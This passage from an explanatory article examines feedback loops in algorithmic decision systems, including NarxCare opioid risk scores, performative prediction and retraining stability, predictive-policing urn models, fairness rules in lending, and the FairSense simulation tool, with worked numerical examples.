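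The loop doesn't seem to depend on retraining. Bamboo Health originally trained the Overdose Risk Score on about 5,000 overdose deaths in one Midwestern state between 2013 and 2016, matched with 500,000 other patients. *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023), a company presentation, describes a new version that Bamboo Health began developing in 2021 and was then introducing. Neither the presentation nor the manual mentions routine retraining. Feedback could also enter through the Narx Scores, which rank patients against others in the same state. If doctors across a state prescribed less and the company then updated its ranking tables, a patient on an unchanged dose would move up the ranking.

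### Which links have evidence

Some evidence supports the link from score to decision. In KFF Health News' *Artificial Intelligence May Influence Whether You Can Get Pain Medication*, Elizabeth Amirault recalls that when she was in severe pain at an Indiana hospital in 2022, a nurse practitioner told her that her Narx Score was too high for him to give her any narcotics. In *What influences Australian pharmacists' decisions to supply opioids?*, Picco, Xia and colleagues report a randomised experiment with invented patients. They found that alerts from prescription databases meaningfully changed pharmacists' willingness to supply the drugs, although those alerts did not come from NarxCare.

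The best evidence that refusals lead to further visits concerns a law. Clinicians in North Carolina, interviewed for *Cookbook medicine*, said that after the state limited opioid prescriptions, some patients had undertreated pain and had to overuse the medical system to get relief. This makes the link plausible for refusals that follow a high score, but none of these studies followed the same patients from a low dose to a higher score to the next refusal. One simulation of a similar loop can't serve as evidence for the link because it was built on the assumption that patients with higher scores visit hospitals more often. The evidence that individual patients were refused because of a score is therefore their own testimony, and the self-reinforcing loop is still a hypothesis.

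The number of patients at risk depends partly on how often a high score is a false alarm. Bamboo Health reports a precision of 73% from a test in a second state, meaning that 73% of the patients it flagged died of an overdose. Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, tried to rebuild the score from the company's 2023 documentation and got a precision of between 1% and 32%. They had to predict other outcomes, such as medication for addiction, which they warn limits the comparison.

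Judging by the maker's own numbers, much of the gap seems to have a simpler explanation. The test included about 400 people who had died and 32,000 who had not. The score flagged 75% of those who had died and 27% of those who had not, which makes 300 correct alarms and 8,640 false ones, a precision of about 3%. The published 73% fits a calculation that assumes the two groups were the same size, since 75/(75 + 27) ≈ 0.73. Many false alarms are acceptable if the score is only used to decide whose record to read more carefully, but if doctors refuse patients because of the flag, nearly all of those refused would not have been among those who died.

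McElfresh, Chen and colleagues add in *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (2023) that no study had measured whether using the Overdose Risk Score helps or harms patients. The possible benefit is also large: they cite 106,699 deaths from drug overdoses of all kinds in the United States in 2021, most of which involved an opioid.

Bamboo Health tells its critics that the Overdose Risk Score does not predict overdoses, that clinicians make the decisions, and that clinicians should never refuse or provide medication solely because of NarxCare. Its 2023 presentation, however, still called the score an indicator of "the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death". Bamboo Health also expects patients with a stable dose from few prescribers and pharmacies to have Narx Scores in the lower half of the range, even at extremely high doses. That is a good answer for patients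 whose treatment is stable, but the loop concerns patients whose doctor has just cut the dose, and a company's instructions don't determine how doctors behave. The manual gives the example of a man with 17 prescribers in a year and a narcotic score of 671, and notes that poor access to care can produce such a record.

### Ways of finding the links

Biswas and colleagues recommend several mapping methods as starting points but do not apply them to NarxCare. The simplest is a causal loop diagram, in which arrows connect quantities. An arrow gets a plus sign if an increase in the first quantity raises the second, and a minus sign if it lowers it. A loop with an even number of minus signs is self-reinforcing, and one with an odd number is self-correcting. For the Narx Scores, a rough diagram contains at least three loops:

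| Path | Minus signs | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score → lower dose from own doctor → more pain → more prescribers → higher score | 2 | Self-reinforcing |
| More pain → more prescribers → more medicine → less pain | 1 | Self-correcting |
| Higher score → less medicine dispensed → lower score | 1 | Self-correcting |

Drawing the diagram takes an afternoon and reveals two self-correcting loops that the original account leaves out. The diagram can't show which loop dominates, because its arrows don't indicate how strong each effect is or how long it takes.

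A stock-and-flow model tracks stocks, which are quantities that accumulate, such as the number of undertreated patients, and the flows that raise or lower them. Suppose 100 patients a month become undertreated and 5% of those already undertreated find adequate care each month. The stock settles at 100/0.05 = 2,000. If doctors become warier and the 5% falls to 4%, the stock will rise toward 2,500, but after a year it will be only about 2,194, less than 40% of the way there. The method is good at showing such delays, but someone has to supply the rates, and readers can mistake a precise-looking curve for evidence when the rates were guesses.

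System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, starts with the losses to prevent. The analyst diagrams who controls what and what information they use, then asks whether each action would be unsafe if someone omitted it, took it when they should not, took it at the wrong time, or stopped it too soon or too late. For a doctor's refusal to prescribe, the analyst would ask how the doctor could find out that it was a mistake. The doctor could not find out from NarxCare, because a patient who goes without medicine produces no new entries. STPA is good at finding missing information like this, even where no loop exists, but it does not calculate whether a series of individually acceptable decisions adds up to harm.

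Dobbe and Wolters (2024), in *Toward Sociotechnical AI*, applied ideas from the same safety tradition to machine learning in finance, but did not carry out a full STPA. They asked people who build and manage models to draw the main steps of their work. The combined drawing covered the work from experiments through deployment to monitoring and centred on technical components. It left out the people affected, the institutions, how staff make decisions and the final outcomes, which make up most of D, s and T in the five-part model. All the organisations used the same outside supplier, so the drawing may not be typical of the industry. The researchers also wrote guidelines for including the missing parts, but did not test them in practice.

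Workshops with affected people can reveal causal links that no database contains. In community-based system dynamics, patients, doctors and others draw the causal diagram themselves. Dobbe and Wolters discuss a 2020 paper by Martin and colleagues that recommends this approach for designing machine-learning systems, but they criticise it for not detailing how the learning technology itself interacts with the rest of the system. Patients could explain what they do after a refusal, which is the part of T that engineers are least able to guess. But Amirault had never heard of a Narx Score before her hospital visit, and patients have no direct access to NarxCare. A workshop with patients alone might identify the refusals without uncovering the score, so doctors and pharmacists need to take part. People who have given up on treatment are also the least likely to attend.

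It makes sense to start with a workshop and a causal loop diagram, then apply STPA to the most consequential decisions, and build a stock-and-flow model only for loops whose rates someone can measure.

### From a map to a long-term requirement

The map shows where harm could build up, and the next task is to state how much is too much. Biswas and colleagues suggest tracking, for example, the percentage of people in a neighbourhood whom doctors deny a prescription. Let F(s) be a measure of unfairness in state s, such as the difference between two groups' refusal rates in percentage points. An evolution trace is one recorded or simulated history s₁, s₂, …, s_k. She and colleagues define two measures for it:

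Average increase = (F(s₁) + F(s₂) + … + F(s_k))/k − F(s₁)

Maximum increase = max F(sᵢ) − F(s₁)

They also mention how quickly a system becomes biased and how often it breaks a limit. For a limit L, the time to violation is the first step i at which F(sᵢ) > L, and the frequency of violation is the share of steps at which F(sᵢ) > L.

Suppose the gap between the groups over six quarters is 2, 2, 9, 1, 1 and 1 points. The sum is 16 and the mean is 2.67, so the average increase is 0.67 points. The maximum increase is 9 − 2 = 7 points. A requirement that the average increase stay below 1 point is met, while a requirement that the maximum increase stay at or below 5 points is broken. A second trace, with gaps of 2, 4, 5, 6, 6 and 7 points, has the opposite result:

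| Measure (L = 5 points) | 2, 2, 9, 1, 1, 1 | 2, 4, 5, 6, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Average increase | 0.67 | 3 |
| Maximum increase | 7 | 5 |
| Time to violation | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
| Frequency of violation | 1 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

The first trace is worse if a single quarter of abrupt refusals can kill people, and the second is worse if the damage comes from years of poorer care. The second trace is also still rising when the record ends, and none of the four measures reflects this.

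Both formulas for the increase subtract the starting value, so they give zero for a system whose gap starts at 20 points and stays there. This matters for NarxCare because its Overdose Risk Score is higher for men from the first day. A team should therefore also limit the gap itself, as well as the refusal rates, since refusing everybody would bring the gap to zero.

A usable requirement for NarxCare might be that, in every quarter for three years, no more than 2% of patients on stable long-term treatment lose it without a medical review, and that the rates for any two groups differ by at most one percentage point. The state databases record when a pharmacy stops dispensing to someone, but not whether a doctor reviewed the case or whether the patient still needed the drug. Checking the requirement would therefore take medical records or a survey, which the team has to plan for before release.

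### Conflicting requirements and unjustified limits

The numbers in that example are invented, and choosing real ones is the least developed part of this step. It is difficult partly because the people involved want different things. In an example from Biswas and colleagues, a requirement to provide enough opioids for each patient can conflict with a state's limit on how much each doctor may prescribe. *Cookbook medicine* describes clinicians and hospitals putting their own legal protection ahead of patients' care. Averaging such demands would hide the conflict. Researchers need to find ways for the parties to record which requirements take priority over which, who decided this, and who is worse off as a result.

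The developers of STORM, a risk model at the US Veterans Health Administration, named the outcomes the tool should change, including overdoses, suicide-related events and the number of cases reviewed, and evaluators then measured its effects on patients in randomised studies, according to McElfresh and colleagues. The same researchers found no document defining which outcomes NarxCare should change. Naming the outcomes is a useful first step because, without it, the parties have no common starting point for negotiating a limit.

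The other difficulty is justifying how much change over time is acceptable. If a gap can grow by 1 point a quarter, and a team needs two quarters to confirm the growth and one to correct it, it has to set the alarm 3 points below the largest tolerable gap. Choosing that largest gap is a value judgement, but evidence can inform the choice, such as data on how often patients come to harm after losing treatment and how many of them recover when they get it back.

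Researchers should also test the maps. Several teams could independently map the same system before release, then later compare their maps with the links that appear once the system is running. That would show how many real loops each method finds and how much the result depends on who does the mapping.

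## Calculating whether a loop settles or runs away

A causal map can't show whether a loop will die out or grow, because that depends on the loop gain. For simple systems, a few lines of algebra give the gain and the point where the loop settles, if there is one.

### A retraining model with a single gain

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, analyses a company that keeps retraining a model on outcomes the model has influenced. One example is a platform that predicts how many minutes visitors will watch each video and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. If the model predicts fₜ minutes for a video in round t, visitors watch it for an average of

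mₜ = αf* + βfₜ

The stable signal f* is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the quality of the video, and α is its weight. The feedback coefficient β is how many minutes watch time rises for each extra minute predicted. It is negative if a higher prediction lowers the outcome, as in a navigation app.

For the next round, the company picks the prediction f that minimises the squared error plus a penalty δf². The company chooses δ, which is zero or more, and a larger δ pulls predictions closer to zero. Apart from a constant, the quantity to minimise is (f − mₜ)² + δf². Its slope is 2(f − mₜ) + 2δf, which is zero at f = mₜ/(1 + δ), so

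fₜ₊₁ = (αf* + βfₜ)/(1 + δ)

At a stable point the next prediction equals the current one. Setting both to f gives

f = αf*/(1 + δ − β)

Subtracting this point from both sides of the update shows that each round multiplies the distance to it by β/(1 + δ), which is the loop gain. Retraining therefore settles if |β| < 1 + δ. If β > 1 + δ, the predictions move further from the point every round, and if β < −(1 + δ), they also switch from one side of it to the other.

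Two videos of equal quality might have first predictions of 10 and 11 minutes. The term αf* is the same for both, so it cancels when we subtract one prediction from the other, and each round multiplies the gap by the gain.

| β | δ | Loop gain | Gap after 24 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.08 minutes |
| 1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 9.8 minutes |
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.12 minutes |

With monthly retraining, 24 rounds take two years. The last row shows that a penalty can stop a loop from running away, but the predictions are then too low.

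In the second row, both predictions grow without limit. If αf* is 2 minutes, they reach about 275 and 285 minutes. The gap between them has grown tenfold, but their ratio has fallen from 1.10 to 1.04. The video is only 20 minutes long, so the straight-line formula would stop applying long before the predictions got that high. The ratio still matters if the platform uses predictions only to rank videos. Hardt proves that if the company rescales its predictions to the same overall size after every round, their proportions approach those of the stable signal for any positive β, from almost any starting point.

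Hardt concludes that retraining converges to the stable signal even when the model's own influence is much stronger. If clicks depend 90% on display rank and 10% on quality, α is 0.1, β is 0.9, and the stable point is 0.1f*/(1 − 0.9) = f*, which is the quality. Retraining takes 22 rounds to remove 90% of the initial error.

The conclusion also assumes that β is the same for every video. Suppose one video has a signal of 2 minutes and a β of 0.8, and a better one has a signal of 3 minutes and a β of 0.5. Without a penalty they settle at 2/0.2 = 10 minutes and 3/0.5 = 6 minutes, so the worse video stays on top. Hardt allows for such differences and finds that the stable point then need not follow the stable signal.

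### Reading the gain from two retraining steps

A company doesn't have to wait for the loop to settle to learn β. Subtracting one update from the next removes the stable signal:

fₜ₊₂ − fₜ₊₁ = (β/(1 + δ)) × (fₜ₊₁ − fₜ)

Suppose δ is zero and three successive versions of the model predict 10, 11 and 11.9 minutes for a video. The changes are 1 and 0.9, and their ratio gives β = 0.9/1 = 0.9. The signal αf* is then 11 − 0.9 × 10 = 2 minutes, and the stable point is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 minutes. With many videos, Hardt's formula takes a weighted average of these ratios, giving most weight to the videos whose predictions changed most.

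The estimate fails if the environment also drifts for outside reasons. Suppose β is still 0.9, but the signal rises from 2 to 2.2 minutes between the two rounds because the school holidays have begun. The predictions are now 10, 11 and 12.1, the ratio of the changes is 1.1, and the company wrongly concludes that its loop is running away. Even with no feedback, a signal that rises steadily by one minute a round produces predictions of 10, 11 and 12, which look like a loop with a gain of exactly 1. A β that changes over time also distorts the ratio, and the company can't distinguish these causes using the predictions alone.

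Sampling error is also a problem, because Hardt's result assumes unlimited data. Near a stable point, the changes between versions are tiny, so a small sampling error in each change can give their ratio almost any value.

Outside data can also help a loop settle. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies retraining when a share of the data comes from a source that the model does not influence. This reduces the bound on the loop gain by the same share, so 20% outside data lowers a bound of 1.1 to 0.88. But the stable point moves whenever the outside data change, and retraining has to track it.

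### When retraining converges in general

Hardt's formula assumes a straight-line response. The 2020 result by Perdomo and colleagues covers responses of any shape, as long as they are weak enough. It uses three numbers:

- ε, the sensitivity, limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models' parameters are a distance d apart, the data they give rise to are at most εd apart.
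- γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its parameters move away from the best fit.
- L measures how much a change in the data can tilt the slope of the error. (The paper calls it β, but it has nothing to do with Hardt's β.)

Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εL/γ. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable point and retraining converges to it. For a model that predicts a single number with squared error, L equals γ, so the condition becomes ε < 1, which matches Hardt's |β| < 1 for the case without a penalty. If the factor is above 1, retraining may still converge, but Perdomo and colleagues show that it can fail to. They also show that it can fail if either of the other two assumptions does not hold.

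The sensitivity ε depends on how many people use the system as well as on its code. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) notes that for a traffic app, ε is roughly proportional to the number of users. If the gain is −0.3 when a tenth of drivers use the app, it would be about −1.2 when four tenths do. The same software would settle in a pilot but cause growing swings once that many drivers used it.

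Decisions with a cut-off break the condition, because a tiny change in a prediction can then have a large effect. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a school helps students whose predicted chance of graduating is below 50%. All the students are alike, and they graduate only if they get help. If the model predicts 0%, the school helps everyone, so everyone graduates. The retrained model then predicts 100%, the school stops helping, and no one graduates. The next model predicts 0% again, and the cycle repeats forever because no stable point exists. Real cut-offs have similar but less extreme effects. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites evidence from Wisconsin's public schools that the likelihood of graduating jumps at the cut-off for extra help.

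Even when a stable point exists, it can be hard to find. According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026), finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD once εL/γ is clearly above 1. Problems in this class have a solution but no known fast method for finding it.

They avoid the difficulty by letting the company choose at random among several models. In the school example, it could use a model that predicts just under 50% half the time and one that predicts just over 50% the other half. Half of the students then graduate, and no other model would fit the resulting data noticeably better. Farina and Perdomo prove that many standard learning methods produce such a stable mixture however people respond to the predictions. The methods must be "no-regret", meaning that in the long run their average error is no worse than that of the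 best fixed model in hindsight. But *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows that even a mixture that is close to stable may not exist if the error is not a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the model's parameters, which is generally the case for neural networks.

### Why a stable point can still be a bad outcome

Stability only means that the model fits the data it gives rise to. The school example shows how little that can have to do with students' interests:

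| Prediction | Students helped | Students who graduate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0% | All | All | 1 |
| Always 50% | None | None | 0.25 |
| Random mix of just under and just over 50% | Half | Half | About 0.25 |

The best policy for the students has the worst possible accuracy. No student gets help under the most accurate single model, and the stable mixture assigns help at random.

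A stable prediction can be exactly right and still do harm. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Suppose, for example, that 70% of one group of borrowers and 30% of another would repay their loans if predictions had no effect. Suppose also that every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50% moves actual repayment 2 points in the same direction, for instance through the interest rate. The stable predictions are then 75% and 25%, and both come true. The lender's records contain no error, although the second group repays less often than it would have without the predictions.

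Minimising the error after deployment makes this worse. The most accurate model in this example predicts 83% and 17%, and actual repayment becomes 77% and 23%. These predictions are slightly wrong on average, but more extreme outcomes are easier to predict, so the total squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2025) distinguishes such steering, in which a company pushes people towards more predictable behaviour, from learning about them.

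A stable point can also be the worst model by the company's own measure. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs a case with a single parameter θ. Deploying θ produces data z = εθ, and the loss is −θz + θ²/2, so the parameter that best fits the current data is εθ. If ε is 0.75, retraining shrinks θ by a quarter each round, toward zero. But the loss the company incurs after deploying θ is (0.5 − 0.75)θ² = −θ²/4, which is highest at zero, so every other model would have done better. The case is artificial, but it meets all the conditions of the 2020 theorem, so a team whose model has converged still has to check the outcome.

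### Patrols and the weight of old records

The patrol model by Ensign and colleagues adds chance. An urn contains one ball for each crime record, red for area A and black for area B. Each day a single officer draws a ball at random, visits the matching area and puts the ball back. The officer finds an incident with probability λ, the area's crime rate, and then adds another ball of the same colour. The model makes the favourable assumption that each visit gives an accurate picture of crime in the area.

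If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of balls from each area eventually settles, but at a random value. Area A's final share follows a beta distribution whose two parameters are the initial numbers of records. If each area starts with one record, every final split is equally likely. The two Oakland districts with the most records in the paper's data had 609 and 379. If their true crime rates were equal, the first district would end up with about 62% of patrols, give or take 1.5 percentage points, because that was its share at the start, and more data would not correct the error.

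So on average, the split stays where it started. For North's recorded share to rise from 52% to 80%, as in the patrol example, the rule must favor the leading district more strongly or the two districts must have different crime rates. For instance, if North starts with 52 records and South with 48, and the commander always sends officers to the district with more records, South gets no new entries and North reaches 80% after 140 new entries.

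Unequal crime rates have a larger effect. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a visit finds an incident 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the share of patrols sent to B approaches 100%. A fair split by their standard would send 48% to A. Visits to B are slightly more likely to find an incident, which brings B more visits, and nothing corrects the imbalance.

The proof does not say how long this takes. As an illustration that is not in the paper, replace the random draws by their averages, and let A and B be the numbers of records. Each then grows in proportion to its size times its crime rate, so if both start at 100,

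B/100 = (A/100)^1.1

For B to reach twice A, (A/100)^0.1 must equal 2, so A = 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 and B = 204,800. That takes about 307,000 further recorded incidents and 2.9 million visits, or 79 years at 100 visits a day. A nine-to-one split would take trillions of recorded incidents. A larger difference in crime rates makes the split grow much faster. If the rates are 10% and 20%, B/100 = (A/100)², and B reaches twice A after only 400 further incidents.

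The speed also depends on whether the department keeps old records. The urn slows down because it keeps every ball, so each new one matters less. In one simulation, Ensign and colleagues gave each ball a 1% chance of being removed each day, which roughly imitates a program that trains only on recent data. Within 1,000 days of starting from the Oakland records, the simulated department was sending all patrols to the district with more crime, although that district's fair share was 57%.

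Keeping old data can also slow recovery. Hardt analyses language models that train partly on text from earlier versions of themselves. If half of each new training set is human text and the company discards older sets, the error halves every round and falls to 0.1% of its original size after ten rounds. If the company keeps everything and adds equal amounts of human and generated text each round, the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of rounds, so about a tenth can remain after 100 rounds.

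Residents' reports change the end point of the urn model, since they arrive whether or not an officer is there. In the example with 10% and 11%, the paper's formula for the long-run share of patrols in area A gives:

| Weight of residents' reports | Patrols in area A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 10% | 38% |
| 50% | 46% |

Even a small amount of independent information prevents the extreme result in this case. But the formula assumes that residents report crime in proportion to how much occurs, and Ensign and colleagues point to considerable evidence against this. They also propose a correction that discards some of the incidents found in heavily patrolled areas.

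### Equal approvals and falling credit scores

The models so far follow a prediction through many rounds. Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, follow people's credit scores through a single round, and they ask whether a fairness rule helps the group it is meant to protect. Let π(x) be the share of a group with score x, τ(x) the proportion of them the bank approves, and ρ(x) the probability that they repay. The group's mean score changes by

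Δμ = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x), where Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

The sum runs over all scores. In the paper's main calculation, repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 75 points (c₊ = 75) and defaulting lowers it by 150 (c₋ = −150). A loan therefore raises the expected score only if the repayment probability ρ satisfies 75ρ > 150(1 − ρ), which means ρ must be above two thirds.

If a default costs the bank four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the bank profits only from borrowers who are more than 80% likely to repay. In that case, a bank that maximises profit stops lending before its loans begin to hurt the average borrower.

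A rule that requires equal approval rates can push it past that point. Suppose a smaller group makes up 18% of applicants. Of every 100 people in that group, 20 have a 90% chance of repaying, 20 have a 70% chance and 60 have a 40% chance. In the larger group, 70 of every 100 have a 90% chance and the other 30 have a 50% chance. Without the rule, the bank would approve 20% of the smaller group and 70% of the larger one.

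To satisfy the rule, the bank can raise one group's lending rate or lower the other's. A loan to someone with a 90% chance of repaying earns 0.9 − 4 × 0.1 = 0.5 units on average, while one to someone with a 40% chance loses 4 × 0.6 − 0.4 = 2 units. Weighted by group size, another percentage point of lending gains 0.82 × 0.5 = 0.41 in the larger group and loses 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 in the smaller one. The gain exceeds the loss, so the bank lends to 70% of each group.

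| Approved in the smaller group | Change in its mean score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 points |
| 40% | +12 points |
| 70% | −6 points |

Raising the smaller group's approval rate from 20% to 40% would have helped the group. At 70%, approval rates are equal, but the defaults outweigh the gains and leave the smaller group worse off on average than if the bank had lent it nothing.

The groups in this example are invented, but Liu and colleagues found the same pattern with about 300,000 real US credit scores from 2003. When the bank lost four times as much on a default as it earned on a repaid loan, equal approval rates lowered the mean score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity and plain profit maximisation did not. When it lost ten times as much, it lent so cautiously that none of the three rules lowered the mean score. They also prove that equal opportunity can cause harm in other conditions,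 so the result does not show that either measure is generally better.

The scores and repayment rates are real data, but the changes of 75 and −150 points are assumptions, and the model assumes that rejected applicants' scores stay the same. It also assumes that the bank knows each group's repayment rates. If the bank underestimates the smaller group's rates, equal approval rates are less likely to cause harm, because the bank was already lending that group too little. Mean credit score also measures only part of borrowers' welfare, since a loan can be worth having even if it ends in a lower score.

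### From a limit to a system's lifetime

These calculations treat one system in isolation, but systems can affect each other. Suppose two video platforms each have a gain of 0.6, and each extra minute that one platform predicts also adds 0.5 minutes to watch time on the other, because visitors share what they have seen. A one-minute rise in both predictions then becomes a 1.1-minute rise in the next round. The combined loop runs away, although each platform would settle on its own. A company that varied only its own predictions would measure a gain of only 0.6 in the next round. Hardt's paper has a matrix version of the condition that covers such cases, but using it requires knowing how much the companies affect each other.

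The environment's behaviour also changes over time. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that in the standard theory, the environment reacts to each model as if it were the first one deployed. Real applicants remember earlier rejections, and drivers sent into a traffic jam twice may stop trusting the app. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to several companies and to environments with memory, but it still guarantees only that a stable mixture exists, not that its effects are acceptable.

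The most practical problem is that theorems describe where a loop ends up, not whether it meets a long-term requirement throughout a fixed period. Suppose a lender retrains monthly and must keep the gap between two groups' approval rates below 5 percentage points for three years. If the gap starts at 2 points and the gain is 1.025 per month, it grows to 2 × 1.025³⁶ ≈ 4.9 points, so the lender meets the requirement even though the loop is running away. With a gain of 0.98, the loop is settling, but a gap that starts at 8 points stays above the limit for almost two years. A team should therefore calculate the gap at each date the requirement covers, for the whole range of plausible gains.

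That range has to be narrow, because with a gain of 1.05 instead of 1.025, the first gap would reach 11.6 points. None of these papers measures a gain in a running system, so it is still unclear whether anyone can estimate it to within a few hundredths from real, drifting data.

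## Simulating the system and its surroundings before release

If nobody knows the gain precisely, a team can simulate the loop with a range of plausible values. The simulation repeats the loop's steps (observation, prediction, decision and changed state) for artificial people, whose details it updates after every round. It can include features that are awkward to handle with algebra, such as cut-offs, restaurants that fill up, or several loops running at once. But the team has to specify how people respond to decisions, and the results depend on those assumptions.

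### Two early simulations

In *To predict and serve?* (2016), Kristian Lum and William Isaac first ran PredPol's published algorithm on Oakland police records of drug crime without letting its predictions change those records. Black residents would have faced targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although the researchers estimated that both groups used drugs at similar rates. In a second stage, they added feedback by increasing recorded crimes by 20% wherever the algorithm sent police and using the enlarged records for later predictions. The predicted difference between targeted places and the rest of the city then grew larger than in the first stage.

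Lum points out in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that the second result holds even if the researchers' estimates of drug use are wrong. However, the result does depend on the 20% figure, which the researchers assumed.

The lending model by Liu and colleagues covered only one round of loans. D'Amour and colleagues at Google extended it to many rounds, as Srinivasan (2020) describes in *ML-fairness-gym*. In the extended model, a lender that followed equal opportunity gave the group with lower credit scores considerably more loans than a profit-maximising lender did, but that group's scores fell further behind.

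The simulation also showed that a lender can satisfy equal opportunity at every step and still violate it over the whole period. Suppose it approves these numbers of people who would repay:

| | Group a | Group b |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 50 of 100 (50%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |
| Year 2 | 270 of 300 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) |
| Both years | 320 of 400 (80%) | 240 of 400 (60%) |

The rates are equal in each year, but most of group b applied in the year when the lender was strict. A long-term requirement should therefore state whether it applies to each year or to the total.

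### FairSense, step by step

FairSense, the tool by She and colleagues, turns this kind of simulation into a procedure that a team can follow while it is still designing a system. In their lending study, the steps were as follows:

1. Choose data to represent the population. The researchers used US credit scores of Black and white borrowers.
2. Write the rules of change. Repaying a loan raises a borrower's score and defaulting lowers it, by amounts that vary randomly.
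3. Turn whatever is undecided or unknown into a parameter with several possible values. The team can choose some of these, such as whether the lender maximises profit or follows equal opportunity. Others belong to the environment, such as how many points a default costs, for which the researchers tried values from 16 to 40.
4. Run the simulation several times for each combination of values, or configuration. Each run produces one evolution trace.
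5. Score each trace against the long-term requirement. Here the score was the maximum increase in the gap between the two groups' approval rates.
6. Rank the parameters by their influence on the scores.

The lending study had five parameters with 2, 8, 4, 4 and 3 possible values, which makes 768 configurations.

To decide how many runs are enough, FairSense uses a stopping rule. If m is the number of traces so far, it stops running a configuration once

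1.96 × (standard deviation of the scores) / (mean score × √m) < 0.05

At that point, the 95% confidence interval for the mean extends less than 5% of the mean to either side. If the gap grows by 4 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 1 point, reaching this precision takes 97 traces. With a standard deviation of 0.3 points, it takes only 9. The lending study also averaged 9 traces per configuration. More traces reduce random error, but they can't correct a wrong rule of change.

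FairSense then fits a regression that predicts the score y from the parameter values p₁, p₂ and so on:

y = Σ βᵢpᵢ + Σ βᵢⱼpᵢpⱼ + ε

The first sum contains each parameter's own effect, the second contains the effects of pairs, and ε is what the regression doesn't explain. The pairwise terms are necessary because one parameter can cancel the effect of another. In the lending study, one parameter sets how cautiously the bank lends. Making the bank less cautious by one standard deviation adds 0.85 percentage points to the growth of the gap if the bank follows equal opportunity. If the bank maximises profit, the pairwise term subtracts 0.84 points, so almost no effect remains. Without that term, the regression would give an average effect of about 0.43 points, which is wrong for both kinds of bank.

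Finally, FairSense calculates how much of the variation in the scores each term explains, and counts a term as influential if it explains at least 1%.

### Lending, opioid scoring and policing

The researchers applied the procedure to three systems:

| | Lending | Opioid scoring | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configurations | 768 | 168 | 105 |
| Traces | 6,844 | 1,780 | 2,304 |
| Measure of unfairness | Gap in approval rates between Black and white applicants | Gap in mean risk score between men and women | Unequal allocation of police between districts |
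| Average change from first to last step | Up 3.2% | From 0.253% to 2.859% | From 0.739% to 21.522% |
| Strongest factor | Lending rule | Type of model | Share of crimes that police discover outside hotspots |
| Variation it explains | 77% | 97% | 69% |

In the lending study, the gap grew by about 2.5 percentage points less when the lender maximised profit than when it followed equal opportunity. The score leaves out the gap at the start, so the profit-maximising lender didn't necessarily have the smaller gap. Srinivasan's comparison of loans and credit scores is another reason not to choose a lending rule from this ranking alone.

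The opioid study used public hospital records and assumed that patients with higher risk scores visit hospitals more often. The choice of model had the largest effect. The gap grew by about 1.1 percentage points more with XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, than with a simple neural network. The study did not include logistic regression, the type of model behind the NarxCare Overdose Risk Score that doctors actually use, so it does not show whether switching models would be an easy repair for a real product.

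In the policing study, a model chose 50 hotspots a day in a city with artificial crimes. Police discovered 80% to 100% of the crimes in hotspots and 20% to 50% elsewhere, depending on the configuration. Patrols became less unequal as police discovered more of the crimes elsewhere. A police department could use this result by keeping some patrols outside the predicted hotspots. However, police discovered fewer crimes in the configurations that distributed patrols most equally, and the last small gain in equality came with a large drop in discoveries.

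### Testing fewer combinations

Running every configuration of the policing study took about 119 hours. FairSense can save time with a covering array, a selection of configurations that includes every combination of values for any two parameters. Three yes-or-no parameters have eight combinations, but four are enough to cover every pair of values: no-no-no, no-yes-yes, yes-no-yes and yes-yes-no. For ten such parameters, 12 configurations can replace all 1,024.

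The two parameters with the most values determine the minimum number of configurations. In the lending study, these had 8 and 4 values, so FairSense needed at least 32 configurations (8 × 4) and used 33.

| Study | All configurations | Covering all pairs | Agreement of the rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending | 2.3 hours | 6 minutes | 0.78 |
| Opioid scoring | 3.9 hours | 39 minutes | 0.62 |
| Policing | 118.6 hours | 39.5 hours | 1.00 |

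The last column gives Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings have the same order and about 0 if they are unrelated. Covering all combinations of three parameters raised tau to 0.89 for lending and 0.71 for opioid scoring, and still saved 80% and 50% of the work. So sampling is good at finding the few factors that matter most, but less good at ranking the minor ones. It can also miss harm that requires three conditions at once. In the yes-or-no example, the four selected runs don't include yes-yes-yes.

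### Restaurants in four American cities

The simulation in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation* (Weng, Mauro and colleagues, 2026) relies more on field data. The researchers used phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago to simulate 4,000 to 8,000 residents in each metropolitan area, with equal numbers from four income groups. The residents kept their real schedules, but an algorithm recommended where they could eat. It offered up to 20 venues within a realistic distance, excluding any that were full that week, and the resident picked one, usually one with a high score. The researchers ran the simulation for about three simulated years, retraining the algorithm every week on the previous four months of visits.

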